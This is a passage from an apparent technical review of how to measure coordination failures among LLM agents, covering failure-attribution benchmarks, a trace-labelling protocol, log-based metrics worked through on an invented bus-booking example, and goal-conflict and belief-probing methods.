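Failure attribution means identifying which agent caused a run to fail, and at which step. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. They report agent accuracy, the share of runs in which a method names the right agent, and step accuracy, the share in which it finds the right step. Finding the agent is easier than finding the step because an agent may act many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one score can rise without the other.

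The standard test is Who&When, a set of 184 failed multi-agent runs with annotated errors. *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor, has 12,326 failed runs, some by single agents. Each one repeats a successful run up to a certain step, where an error was injected. According to *ReCast* (2026), the set includes only cases in which the outcome changed from success to failure.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) reports results on both. In its method, a language model maps which steps use information from earlier steps, lists suspicious steps, and traces how each one affected later work. The model then judges which correction would have made the run succeed, without rerunning it. The table compares this method with showing a model the whole trace and asking for the error. Both methods use GLM-5.2. The *Who&When Pro* figures come from 300 text runs, except for agent accuracy, which comes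 from 89.

| | Who&When, plain prompt | Who&When, DeFA | Pro, plain prompt | Pro, DeFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right agent | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.4% | 85.4% |
| Right step | 17.9% | 52.7% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| Within three steps | 68.5% | 71.7% | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Right failure mode | not tested | not tested | 28.0% | 41.0% |

On Who&When, DeFA is far better than the plain prompt at naming the exact step, but most of its advantage disappears if an answer within three steps is good enough. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the plain prompt was slightly better at getting within three steps. A developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway may therefore gain little from DeFA.

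The high scores on *Who&When Pro* may not carry over to natural failures, since an injected error could stand out more than one the agents make themselves. The benchmark's files can also reveal where the errors are, so *BLADE* (2026) removed the metadata that did this before running its tests. Long traces are also difficult. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results on Who&When in which step accuracy fell from about 15% for ten-step traces to almost zero near 100 steps.

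The weakest figure in the table, DeFA's accuracy at naming the failure mode, matters most for measuring misalignment. Even where DeFA found the right step in 80% of runs, it named the right failure mode in only 41%. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, a web-browsing agent retrieves a table of films, and an assistant leaves one film out when comparing two rankings. DeFA correctly picks the assistant's step, but a misalignment study also has to establish whether the assistant disregarded what its partner had sent or misread a table, as an agent working alone might have done.

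Attribution also can't measure the misalignment rate, because it covers only failed runs and usually identifies one error in each. It is more useful for fixing problems. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a system that turns past runs into reusable instructions, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system used its own analysis.

### When there is no single decisive step

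In some failures, several steps fit the definition of a decisive error. In the AppWorld login, the supervisor could have sent the phone number at the start, the phone agent could have reported the username format, or the supervisor could have asked for the format after the first error. Any of these would probably have prevented the failure. An annotator who always picks the earliest mistake would choose the supervisor's first instruction, although only the phone agent had the app's documentation. One who also checks whether the agent could have known better, as DeFA's final judge does, might choose the phone agent instead.

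Other failures have no such step. If two agents each make an error that is enough to ruin the result, the task still fails when only one error is corrected. For failures with joint causes, Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This works if partial improvement is measurable, but on a pass-or-fail task, correcting either error alone may not reduce the failure at all.

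Experts also differ on what the agents should have done. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 289 runs in which three screened experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. For example, one analyst might expect the agents to search the web first, while another might accept an attempt to solve the task with code.

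These figures don't directly measure disagreement about the decisive step, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. Some of the disagreement may also be due to oversights, as the two MASIF auditors' findings suggest. In and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks underrated language models by accepting only one answer. They instead rank steps by how many experts blamed them and compare this ranking with one built from a model's repeated answers. On this measure, where a perfect ranking scores 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs from a hand-designed system and 0.79 on runs from automatically generated ones. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. The models are clearly better than chance at pointing to steps worth reading, but ranking the suspected steps doesn't show which correction would have worked.

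### A protocol for inspecting traces

Developers can use the following procedure to compare misalignment in two versions of a team. The first six steps are a pilot study, which provides the error rates used in the last two.

1. Decide in advance which modes count as misalignment, then draw successful and failed runs at random from both versions. If the sample has equal numbers of each outcome, weight the results afterwards. For a team that succeeds 70% of the time, misalignment in 20% of successes and 60% of failures means an overall rate of 32%, not 40%.

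2. Hide the version and the outcome. Remove system names, dates and the grader's verdict, and let readers see the final answer only after they have labelled everything before it. Ask them to guess the version and the outcome as well. If they are right much more often than chance, the hiding has failed.

3. Take open notes on about 50 traces before applying any labels, so that an existing list doesn't determine what readers see. When Pitre and colleagues drew random samples from their 3,211 failed debates, 50 traces were enough to find all the broad categories but only 80.8% of the 26 detailed labels. With 500 traces they found 95.4%. Poor information sharing was among the slowest to appear, so its absence from a small sample means little.

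4. Write definitions with an example and a near miss for each mode, then have two people independently label a fresh set of traces. The experts who worked for In and colleagues needed about 31 minutes for a run that averaged 33 steps.

5. Report agreement for each mode, with the number of traces that both readers marked, that only one marked, and that neither marked. For a mode with a handful of cases, these counts are more informative than kappa.

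6. Have a third person settle the disagreements, but keep the original labels. If the discussion changes a definition, relabel the earlier traces and measure agreement again on new ones. The settled labels then serve as the standard for testing a model annotator.

7. Correct the model annotator's rates separately for each version. Suppose that its recall is 0.77 for the old version but 0.60 for the new one, perhaps because the traces are longer. With a specificity of 0.97, a true rate of 30% in both would appear as 25% and 20%, a false improvement. Estimating recall to within ten points takes about 70 cases of a mode, or 1,400 random traces if it occurs in one run out of 20. Oversampling traces that the model has flagged reduces this number, but the sample must also include unflagged traces, and the developer must weight the two groups.

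8. Estimate how many runs the main comparison needs. The 430 or so runs of each version needed to detect a fall in misalignment from 10% to 5% assume perfect labels. With a recall of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.97, the visible fall is only from 10.4% to 6.7%, and the number rises to about 900. Uncertainty about the annotator's own error rates raises it further.

At 31 minutes per trace, one person would need 930 hours to read those 1,800 runs. A model could label them for about $3,200 at the average price of the MAST annotator. For most developers, the practical choice is therefore to have a model label all the runs and people check a sample.

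The calculation assumes a single comparison chosen in advance. A developer who tests 14 independent modes at the 5% level has about a 51% chance of finding at least one false difference. Stricter thresholds reduce this risk but require more runs. When Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of organising agents on 100 forecasting questions, no difference between any pair remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

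## Metrics computed from interaction logs

Labelling traces takes time or money, and the labels contain errors. A program can instead calculate process metrics, such as the number of messages or their similarity, directly from the log. In *ForestBench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a program scored 1,000 traces in 0.7 seconds, while a language model took about 34 minutes to judge them. Showing that such metrics measure misalignment is harder. Several published metrics include the run's success in their formulas, so they partly duplicate accuracy.

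### Turning a run into a graph

Most of these metrics treat a run as a graph, a set of nodes with links between them. *GEMMAS* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses one node for each agent and adds a link wherever one agent's output is available to another. Chen and colleagues use one node for each action (a message, tool call or decision) and add a link wherever a later action receives information from an earlier one. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses actions as nodes, but it determines the links by using a language model to judge whether one action helped make another possible.

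An invented run illustrates the formulas. Three agents have to decide how many buses a school needs for a trip. The registrar has the headcount of 120 pupils and 12 staff, the transport agent has the bus capacity of 44 seats, and the planner submits the answer.

| Action | What happens | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The registrar tells the transport agent that 120 pupils and 12 staff are going | Action 3 |
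| 2 | The registrar sends the planner the same message | Action 5 |
| 3 | The transport agent tells the planner that a bus has 44 seats and that 132 people need three buses | Action 5 |
| 4 | The transport agent looks up parking charges | Nothing |
| 5 | The planner divides 120 by 44, gets 2.7 and rounds up | Action 6 |
| 6 | The planner submits 3 | |

The planner ignored the staff, although both messages it received included them. The answer is still right because 132 people exactly fill three buses. A useful metric should register the ignored input even though the run succeeded.

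### Similarity between messages

Lee and colleagues designed their Information Diversity Score to show whether agents contribute different things or repeat each other. For each pair of agents, a program calculates how similar their outputs are in wording, giving rare words more weight, and in meaning, using vectors from the language model BERT. The similarity of the pair is the average of the two. The score is then:

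diversity = sum of [weight × (1 − similarity)] / sum of weights

The sums run over all pairs of agents. A pair gets a weight of 1 if the two agents have a direct channel, and 1 more if one agent's output depends on the other's earlier output, so pairs with neither link have a weight of 0.

In the bus run, every pair has both kinds of link, so the weights are equal. Suppose the similarity is 0.5 between the registrar and the transport agent, 0.6 between the registrar and the planner, and 0.7 between the transport agent and the planner. The diversity score is then (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.40.

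It is unclear whether a higher diversity score is better. Agents that contribute different facts score high, but so do agents that don't address each other's messages. If the planner had repeated the staff numbers back to the registrar to confirm them, the agents would have cooperated better, but their outputs would have been more similar and their diversity score lower. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the most diverse of four teams running on Qwen2.5-7B had a diversity score of 0.52 and the lowest accuracy, 50%. The two least diverse teams both had a diversity score of 0.38, and their accuracies were about 59% and 60%.

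*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measures almost the same property but gives it the opposite name, redundancy, defined as the average similarity in meaning between agents' outputs. If the three similarities in the bus run were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, redundancy would be 0.70. Elsewhere, the paper describes redundancy as the fraction of subtasks that more than one agent performed. The two definitions differ because agents can write similar text about different subtasks.

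Chen and colleagues use mean uptake to measure whether agents take up what others send them. This is the share of links where the similarity between the two texts exceeds a fixed threshold, and it ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the six systems they compared. But similar text doesn't prove that an agent used the information. The planner wrote about 120 pupils and 44 seats, so both messages might pass the threshold even though the planner left out the staff. In the painting problem from the MAST data, the agent that accepted its partner's answer of 49 and then submitted 14 could also pass.

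Two simpler metrics don't depend on a similarity threshold. Content redundancy is the share of actions that repeat the text of an earlier action. It is 1 − 5/6 = 0.17 in the bus run because the registrar sent one message twice. Node validity is the share of actions before the final one that feed into a later action. It is 4/5 = 0.80 here because nobody used the parking charges. Both values would have been the same if the planner had counted the staff.

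### Metrics that contain the outcome

Lee and colleagues also propose the Unnecessary Path Ratio, which is meant to show how much communication was superfluous:

unnecessary path ratio = 1 − (number of necessary paths / number of all paths)

A path is a chain of agents along which information can travel. The program takes the correct answer as an input and counts how many agents on the path gave that answer. If at least half did, the program labels the path necessary. It doesn't check whether any message changed what its receiver did.

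The bus run has four paths if we count every chain of two or more agents. The program counts the registrar as wrong because it never stated a number of buses.

| Path | Agents with the right answer | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar, transport agent | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Registrar, planner | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Transport agent, planner | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Registrar, transport agent, planner | 2 of 3 | Yes |

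The ratio is 0. If the transport agent had sent only the number of seats and left the calculation to the planner, only the planner would have given the right answer. The first and last paths would then count as unnecessary, raising the ratio to 0.5, even though the planner would have needed the transport agent's message just as much as before. In this small network, the ratio depends only on how many agents state the right answer. It is 0 for two or three agents, 0.5 for one and 1 for none. Three agents that each solved the whole problem alone and ignored every message would also score 0.

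The best-known result for these metrics comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Lee and colleagues compared two teams of agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, one in which every agent could communicate with every other and one in which a method called G-Designer had optimised the communication links.

| | Fully connected team | G-Designer team | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.6% | 87.4% | 2.1% |
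| Information diversity | 0.39 | 0.44 | 12.8% |
| Unnecessary paths | 0.40 | 0.08 | 80% |

The two teams clearly differed in more than final accuracy. But the fall in unnecessary paths means that more paths had enough agents with the right answer, which could have several causes. Individual agents may have made fewer mistakes, or the method may have changed which agents were linked. Each team also included an adversarial agent told to suggest plausible wrong solutions. Suppose two of the other three agents are right and one is wrong. If all four are fully connected, 3 of the 11 paths count as unnecessary, a ratio of 0.27. Removing the adversary lowers the ratio to 0, although the other three agents give the same answers and cooperate no better.

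The ratio uses the answers of all the agents, so it can differ from the final accuracy. On SVAMP, another set of school problems, a team using the link-removal method AgentPrune had 87% accuracy even though 97% of its paths were counted as unnecessary. Most agents on almost every path must have been wrong, or the program must have failed to find their answers. The agent that combined the results might have solved the problems alone, but the ratio doesn't measure this.

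Shu and colleagues measure which actions contributed to success. Their benchmark is an online role-playing game in which 3 to 20 agents with different skills and equipment have to complete a joint task, such as crafting a staff or defeating several monsters. The agents can't see each other's observations or internal states, so they coordinate through chat. For each successful run, the researchers calculate Causal Collaboration Effectiveness:

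causal collaboration effectiveness = contributing actions / all actions

A language model, GPT-4.1, first picks out the actions that directly achieved the goal. It then goes back through the run one round at a time and marks every action that helped make an already marked action possible. Its instructions are to include any action that was "even somewhat helpful". In one example, a lumberjack's agent passes logs to a woodworker and a wizard, who need them to make a staff. GPT-4.1 marked 12 of the run's 27 actions, so the score is 44%.

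In the bus run, the trace starts from the planner's submission and leads back through its calculation to the transport agent's message and the registrar's two messages. Only the search for parking charges did not contribute, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. The score would have been the same if the planner had counted the staff.

Failed tasks score 0 by definition, and the published averages include them. Dividing a model's average by its success rate therefore gives its average over successful tasks alone.

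| Model | Average over all tasks | Success rate | Average over successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.320 | 52% | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.294 | 45% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.206 | 36% | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 0.125 | 20% | 0.63 |

Gemini's average over all tasks and its success rate are both 2.6 times DeepSeek's. Among successful tasks, the highest average is only 1.14 times the lowest, so almost all of the spread between the four models comes from how often they succeed. Shu and colleagues conclude from DeepSeek's average of 0.125 that nearly 88% of its actions were wasted, but 80 percentage points of this come from counting every action in a failed task as useless.

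Two models added later show that the metric can reflect more than success. Muse-Glimmer-30B succeeded slightly more often than GPT-5 Mini (38%), but its average was only 0.128, or 0.34 over successes. Provisional results for Gemma 4 26B give 0.32. In their successful runs, these models took many more actions that made no progress. Some of these actions may have been coordination failures, but an agent that wanders alone also lowers the score.

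The outcome also makes the metric look more stable than it is. Shu and colleagues repeated the calculation with two other judge models and found the same ranking of the four original models each time. But all three judges worked with the same successes and failures, and dividing their averages by the success rates gives a different ranking for each judge.

| Model | GPT-4.1 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Llama-4 Maverick as judge |
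|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Judgments of individual actions are reasonably consistent, with a human annotator agreeing with GPT-4.1 on 69 of 84 (kappa 0.64). But the differences between models in successful runs are so small that changing the judge can reverse them. The averages also cover different tasks, and DeepSeek's 20 successes were probably on easier tasks than many of Gemini's 52. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that all the models solved.

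### Overhead, efficiency and error amplification

Kim and colleagues tested whether coordination metrics can predict how well a system performs. They ran 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and one of five ways of organising the work. One of the five was a single agent, which served as the baseline. In the independent design, agents work alone and the system joins their outputs. In the decentralised design, agents debate each other, and in the centralised design, they report to an orchestrator. The hybrid design combines an orchestrator with some direct exchange between agents.

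Overhead is the number of extra turns that a team takes compared with a single agent:

overhead = (team turns − single-agent turns) / single-agent turns

If a single agent needed four turns for the bus problem and the team took six, overhead would be 50%. Efficiency divides the success rate by the relative number of turns:

efficiency = success rate / (team turns / single-agent turns)

For the bus run alone, efficiency is 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, and it would be 0 if the answer were wrong. Efficiency reflects only accuracy and cost, not any other aspect of how the agents worked together.

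Error amplification is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the traces. Kim and colleagues also counted coordination failures directly, which they define as misinterpreted messages, conflicts over who does what, and agents having out-of-date information about each other.

| Design | Success rate | Overhead | Redundancy | Efficiency | Error amplification | Coordination failures |
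|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 0% | 0 | 0.466 | 1.0 | none possible |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 0.48 | 0.234 | 17.2 | 0% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 0.50 | 0.132 | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 0.41 | 0.120 | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 0.46 | 0.074 | 5.1 | 12.4% |

Independent agents have an amplification of 17.2, but they failed only 1.18 times as many tasks as a single agent (63.0% versus 53.4%). The comparison between 17.2 and 4.4 is also weak evidence about misread messages, because independent agents don't exchange any. They have the highest amplification and no coordination failures, while the hybrid design has the second-lowest amplification among the teams and by far the most coordination failures. Amplification seems to reflect whether anyone checks the agents' work before the system combines it, which matters for reliability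 but is different from whether agents understand each other.

The researchers then fitted a regression to predict performance from the model's capability, the task, the number of agents and the coordination metrics. None of the coordination metrics significantly predicted performance by itself. The p-values were 0.78 for redundancy, 0.66 for error amplification, 0.73 for efficiency, 0.61 for overhead and 0.59 for the number of messages per turn. With only capability, number of tools and number of agents, the regression explained 36.0% of the variation in performance across configurations not used to fit it. The full version, with 20 parameters, explained 37.3%.

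The product of amplification and the single agent's score did have a negative coefficient (p = 0.022), which suggests that amplification goes with worse performance mainly on tasks that a single agent already does well. The result remained statistically significant when the researchers allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.030), but not when they corrected for testing 19 terms. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), and its abstract highlights this effect.

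The metrics could be valid despite the lack of a direct effect, because even a good measure of misalignment could fail to predict accuracy if the last agent often rescues misaligned runs, as it does in Team B. The regression also had little chance of finding an effect. Kim and colleagues calculated one value of each metric for each design and used it for every model and benchmark, so redundancy takes only five values across the 260 configurations. Five designs allow at most four independent comparisons, which is too few to separate the effects of five coordination metrics and the number of agents. The p-value of 0.78 therefore can't show whether a run in which agents repeat each other is more likely to fail than another run of the same team.

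A significant coefficient would have the same limitation. It would show that some designs do better than others, but any property that differs between the designs could be the reason. To learn whether redundancy or amplification matters, the researchers would have to calculate that metric for every run and compare runs with the same design, model and task.

### Whether a message was needed

*Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game* (Jian, Li et al., 2026) measures communication without using the final result. Its agents construct buildings in Minecraft and often run into problems such as missing materials. A gate determines whether an agent should solve the problem alone or ask its teammates, based on how important the blocked step is, how much later work depends on it, how easily the agent could fix the problem, whether a teammate could help with less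 effort, and whether earlier requests failed. A language model decides borderline cases.

The unnecessary escalation rate measures how often agents ask for help when they could have solved the problem themselves. The effective communication rate is the share of exchanges that soon lead to a verified change relevant to the task, such as a teammate handing over missing material. The researchers added the gate and a private memory for each agent to two existing systems, then tested the systems on tasks that divide materials among agents.

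| | MindCraft | MindCraft with gate | VillagerAgent | VillagerAgent with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary escalation | 61.3% | 16.0% | 73.3% | 17.4% |
| Effective communication | 46.2% | 81.3% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Task success | 21.5% | 32.8% | 22.0% | 34.6% |

These metrics measure inter-agent misalignment more directly than most of the others because each compares a request with what the agent needed at that moment. Both useful and useless exchanges can occur whether the building succeeds or fails. However, the improvement is partly due to how the researchers chose the gate's settings. They penalised requests that achieved nothing, so the gate was likely to do well on a metric that counts such requests.

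The rate of effective communication can also rise while the number of effective exchanges falls. The unmodified MindCraft sent an average of 78 messages, and the complete version sent 11. If each message were a separate exchange, the number of effective ones would have fallen from 36 to 9. That could be an improvement if the agents had learned to manage without the other 27, but they may also have stopped making some useful requests.

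Neither rate counts requests that an agent should have made but didn't. A team that never communicates has no unnecessary escalations, even if every agent is waiting for something a teammate has. A developer should also report a missed-request rate, the share of problems that an agent could not solve alone and did not raise. The researchers' test set would be suitable, since 50 of its 200 MindCraft episodes require collaboration.

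The unnecessary escalation rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Suppose agents meet ten problems, six of which they could solve alone, and ask for help with five, including two of those six. Dividing by the six problems they could solve alone gives 33%, which is how often they ask for help when they don't need it. Dividing by the five requests gives 40%, which is the share of requests that are unnecessary.

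### Comparison with successful runs

Most metrics in this section describe what agents did, so they can't detect omissions, such as a message that nobody sent. Chen and colleagues detect omissions by comparing each run with ten successful runs on the same task. If the successful teams always had an agent check the answer and the new team didn't, the new team gets a lower score. Their benchmark covers 844 tasks in reasoning, programming, web search and tool use.

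The similarity between two runs has three parts:

similarity = 0.4 × roles + 0.4 × links + 0.2 × size

The first part compares the roles behind the actions, and the second compares which roles pass information to which. Each of these two parts is the number of items the two runs share divided by the number that appear in either run. The third part compares the numbers of actions and links. The Forest Match score is a weighted average over the ten reference runs, with more weight on runs that were simpler and used fewer tokens.

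Suppose that in a reference run for the bus problem, the registrar and the transport agent each send the planner one message, and the planner calculates and submits the answer.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | 4 shared actions / 6 in total | 0.67 |
| Links | 3 shared types / 4 in total | 0.75 |
| Size | average of 4/6 actions and 3/4 links | 0.71 |

The similarity is 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.71 = 0.71. It is below 1 because of the duplicate message and the search for parking charges. The planner's mistake doesn't affect the score because the formula doesn't measure what the messages contain or what agents do with them.

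The Forest Match score doesn't use the result of the run it evaluates, though all the reference runs were successful. The six systems had similar accuracies, from 53.1% to 56.9%, while their scores ranged from 0.316 to 0.421. The most accurate system, a debate between agents, had the lowest score. Its structure differed from that of most reference runs. On software repair tasks, where more of the successful runs involved reviewing and revising, debate had the highest score. A low score therefore means that a team worked in an unusual way, which may or may not be a problem.

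The reference runs also have a weakness, because the agents that produced them knew the correct answer. Teams that have to find the answer may need to exchange more information. When the researchers rebuilt the references for 30 tasks without giving the agents the answer, the scores changed, but the ranking of the systems stayed nearly the same.

### Two tests for a log metric

Before using a log metric to measure misalignment, a developer can test whether it varies among runs with the same outcome and whether it changes when someone deliberately introduces misalignment. Two variations on the bus run show why both tests help. In one, the planner counts the staff and again submits 3. In the other, it ignores the staff as before, but the buses have only 40 seats, so the group needs four and the planner's answer is wrong.

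| Metric | Staff ignored, answer right | Staff counted, answer right | Staff ignored, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary path ratio | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Causal collaboration effectiveness | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Efficiency | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Overhead | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Content redundancy | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Similarity to the reference run | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The first two columns differ only in misalignment, and no metric in the table distinguishes them, although diversity and uptake might differ slightly depending on how the planner words its calculation. The first and third columns contain the same misalignment, but three of the metrics differ because the answer differs.

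For the first test, the developer should examine successes and failures separately. Causal collaboration effectiveness is 0 for every failure but can vary among successes. Kim and colleagues' metrics, as used in their regression, are the same for every run of a given design. Lee and colleagues give an encouraging example from MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems. Two teams both had 99.4% accuracy, but 16% of one team's paths were unnecessary, compared with 0% of the other's. However, this difference could reflect the skill of individual agents, because the formula still depends on whether each agent was right.

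Variation is only a minimum requirement, since a random number would also vary. A stronger test is to have people label a sample of successful runs for misalignment, then check whether the metric is higher in the misaligned ones. As in any labelling study, this requires measuring the labellers' error rates and hiding task outcomes from them, but the sample can be much smaller than the set of runs the metric will later cover.

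Chen and colleagues carried out a form of the second test. They deleted actions, redirected links, swapped roles and inserted irrelevant or duplicate content in recorded runs. Structural damage consistently lowered Forest Match, and the content redundancy metric detected the duplicates. The falls in Forest Match were modest. The largest, from removing actions with a probability of one half, was 0.058, about half the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring systems. Because the researchers changed the graphs after the runs had finished, the test shows that the formula responds to damage but not that real misalignment produces graphs like these.

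A better test is to interfere while the agents are working, for example by deleting increasing amounts of what one agent writes to the others. Shu and colleagues came close to this when they switched off chat and success fell from 52% to 22.9%, but they reported only success, rounds and messages for those runs. Their metric would have fallen anyway because more tasks would have scored 0, so the average over successful runs would be the informative figure.

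Damaged teams will succeed mainly on easy tasks, which may require few actions and little help between agents, so their successful runs could look more efficient than those of undamaged teams. The experimenter should therefore compare runs on tasks that the team solved both with and without the damage. If the metric doesn't differ between those runs, it provides no evidence of misalignment beyond what accuracy already provides.

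## Measuring whether agents' goals, beliefs and actions fit together

None of the log metrics could show whether the planner in the bus example had counted the staff. A more direct approach is to check whether the agents' goals are compatible, whether they believe the same things about the task and each other, and whether their actions complement one another. A team can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

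### Scores for conflicting goals

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, define misalignment as the probability that two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals. An evaluator divides the agents' activity into problem areas and gives each pair of goals a conflict value from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive). Each agent also gets a weight from 0 to 1 for how important the area is to it. The score for one area is:

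misalignment = average over all pairs of agents of [conflict × √(weight of one agent × weight of the other)]

Their worked example involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. For groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price, which fits well with the other two agents' goals. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, the retailer wants to clear its stock, and the recommender is set to maximise the value of each purchase.

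| Pair | Groceries | Household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.08 | 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 × 0.89 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.77 = 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.09 | 0.3 × 0.84 = 0.25 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The overall score, 0.26, is the average of the two areas' scores. It depends on values that Kierans and colleagues chose. If they had set the conflict between customer and recommender at 0.6 instead of 0.9, the household score would have been 0.35. The method assumes that the evaluator already knows every agent's goals, and they leave open how to learn them.

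Averaging can also hide a serious conflict. In a second case, a self-driving car meets a pedestrian, and the areas are eight kinds of traffic incident. Even if the car's and pedestrian's goals conflicted completely in all eight, the score would be only 0.21, because most of the weights are low. The score for collisions with pedestrians alone would be 0.70. The score also depends on team size. With full weights and mutually exclusive goals, two opposed agents score 1, while four agents split two against two score 0.67.

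The main limitation for agents with a common task is that two agents with the same goal have a conflict value of 0 by definition, so the AppWorld team with the failed login would score 0. The score could still help check role prompts before a run, for example if one agent must release the software by a deadline and another must block the release until it has found every bug.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, derive the damage that different goals cause instead of assigning a conflict value. Two agents take turns adjusting a shared estimate in a linear regression problem. Each has its own examples and moves the estimate a small step towards the answer that fits them. If the targets differ, the estimate settles between them. With a single number to estimate, the result for small steps is:

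agent U's final error = distance between targets × W's pull / (W's pull + U's pull)

An agent's pull on the estimate depends on how strongly its examples constrain the answer. If W's target is 10, U's target is 20 and both pull equally, the estimate settles at 15. If W pulls three times as hard, the estimate settles at 12.5, so U's error is 7.5.

When there are several numbers to estimate, each target has a direction and a length. Cosentino and colleagues prove bounds on the error that rise with the angle between the targets. For two targets of length 1 and equal pull in every direction, each agent's error is the sine of half the angle: 0.05 at 6 degrees, 0.71 at 90 degrees and almost 1 at 174 degrees. Small transformers trained for the task followed the predictions. But the angle does not fully measure the difference between targets, since two targets can point the same way and have different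 lengths.

Anyone who knows both targets and both sets of examples can calculate these errors before the agents interact. Inferring the goals from the errors is much less reliable. An agent that knows enough about its partner can choose examples that bring it exactly to its own target while the partner misses its target, so an error of zero doesn't prove that the goals match. In a real team, a remaining error could also come from lack of skill. Cosentino and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini only on the same regression problems and caution that the results don't directly explain how agents collaborate on open-ended work, where goals written in ordinary language have no obvious angle between them.

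### Asking agents what they believe

To compare beliefs, a developer can pause a run, copy each agent with its conversation so far, and ask every copy the same questions. The answers never enter the real run, so the questions can't change what the agents do next. The failed login illustrates three kinds of question a developer could ask.

| Subject | Example | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
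| State of the task | What is the username for this account? | The other agent's answer, and the documentation |
| Partner's knowledge | Does the supervisor know what form the username takes? | The supervisor's own answer |
| Next step | What will the phone agent do next? | What the phone agent then does |

The score for each kind is the share of answers that match. Agents need to be able to answer "I don't know", because a forced guess would look like a belief.

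Such questions could help determine whether the phone agent had noticed the username format, which wasn't clear from the trace. If its copy answers "the phone number" right after opening the documentation, the agent had the information available and didn't pass it on. If the copy answers "the email address", the agent probably misread the page. The test isn't conclusive, because the documentation is still in the copy's conversation, and the question may prompt the copy to look again and retrieve information the agent hadn't used.

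The wording of a question matters for the same reason. In the bus run, asking "How many staff are going?" would remind the planner of the people it had left out. "How many people need a seat?" is less of a hint, and an answer of 120 would reveal the mismatch with the registrar's figure of 132, even though the planner submitted the right number of buses.

Agents' stated beliefs can also match when their actions don't, as when the agent in the painting problem accepted its partner's answer but submitted its own. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) scores whether a model chooses the right action for a situation, so it doesn't rely on the model's stated beliefs. It tests whether the model can recognize another agent's false belief, distinguish what that agent knows from what it merely believes, tell whether that agent intends to cooperate, and recognize that the model itself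 may lack information others have. The AppWorld supervisor needed to recognize that it might lack information, but it never asked what form the username should take.

An agent that can see its partner walking to a cupboard can answer a question about the partner's next step without predicting anything. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated physical space, therefore separates reacting to a partner's visible state from anticipating its behaviour. It also separates knowledge about the partner from knowledge about the objects around it. Shared context helped mainly by shortening a final period in which only one partner was still working, while the division of labour hardly changed. A developer who saw only the faster finish might have credited it to a better understanding of the partner.

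Researchers who study human teams call the overlap in members' understanding a shared mental model. They commonly ask each member separately to rate how closely pairs of task concepts are related. They then compare the members' ratings with each other for similarity and with an expert's for accuracy. Researchers can also infer beliefs from what people say. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) uses recorded dialogues between a searcher and a remote director. A language model, a person without access to the scene and a person who had seen video of it each wrote down the beliefs, commitments and goals of both team members, and the study counted the discrepancies. With AI agents, a developer can also question an exact copy at any point without interrupting the original, which is impossible with people.

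### Questions built from real failures

ToMAS, the set of test questions that Ishfaq and Melo made from MAST traces, shows how hard it is to write good questions about a partner's knowledge. In each trace, an agent had to act without taking into account its partner's identifiable role, belief, intention or state of knowledge. The trace also had to show what a better action would have been and allow a clear question and answer.

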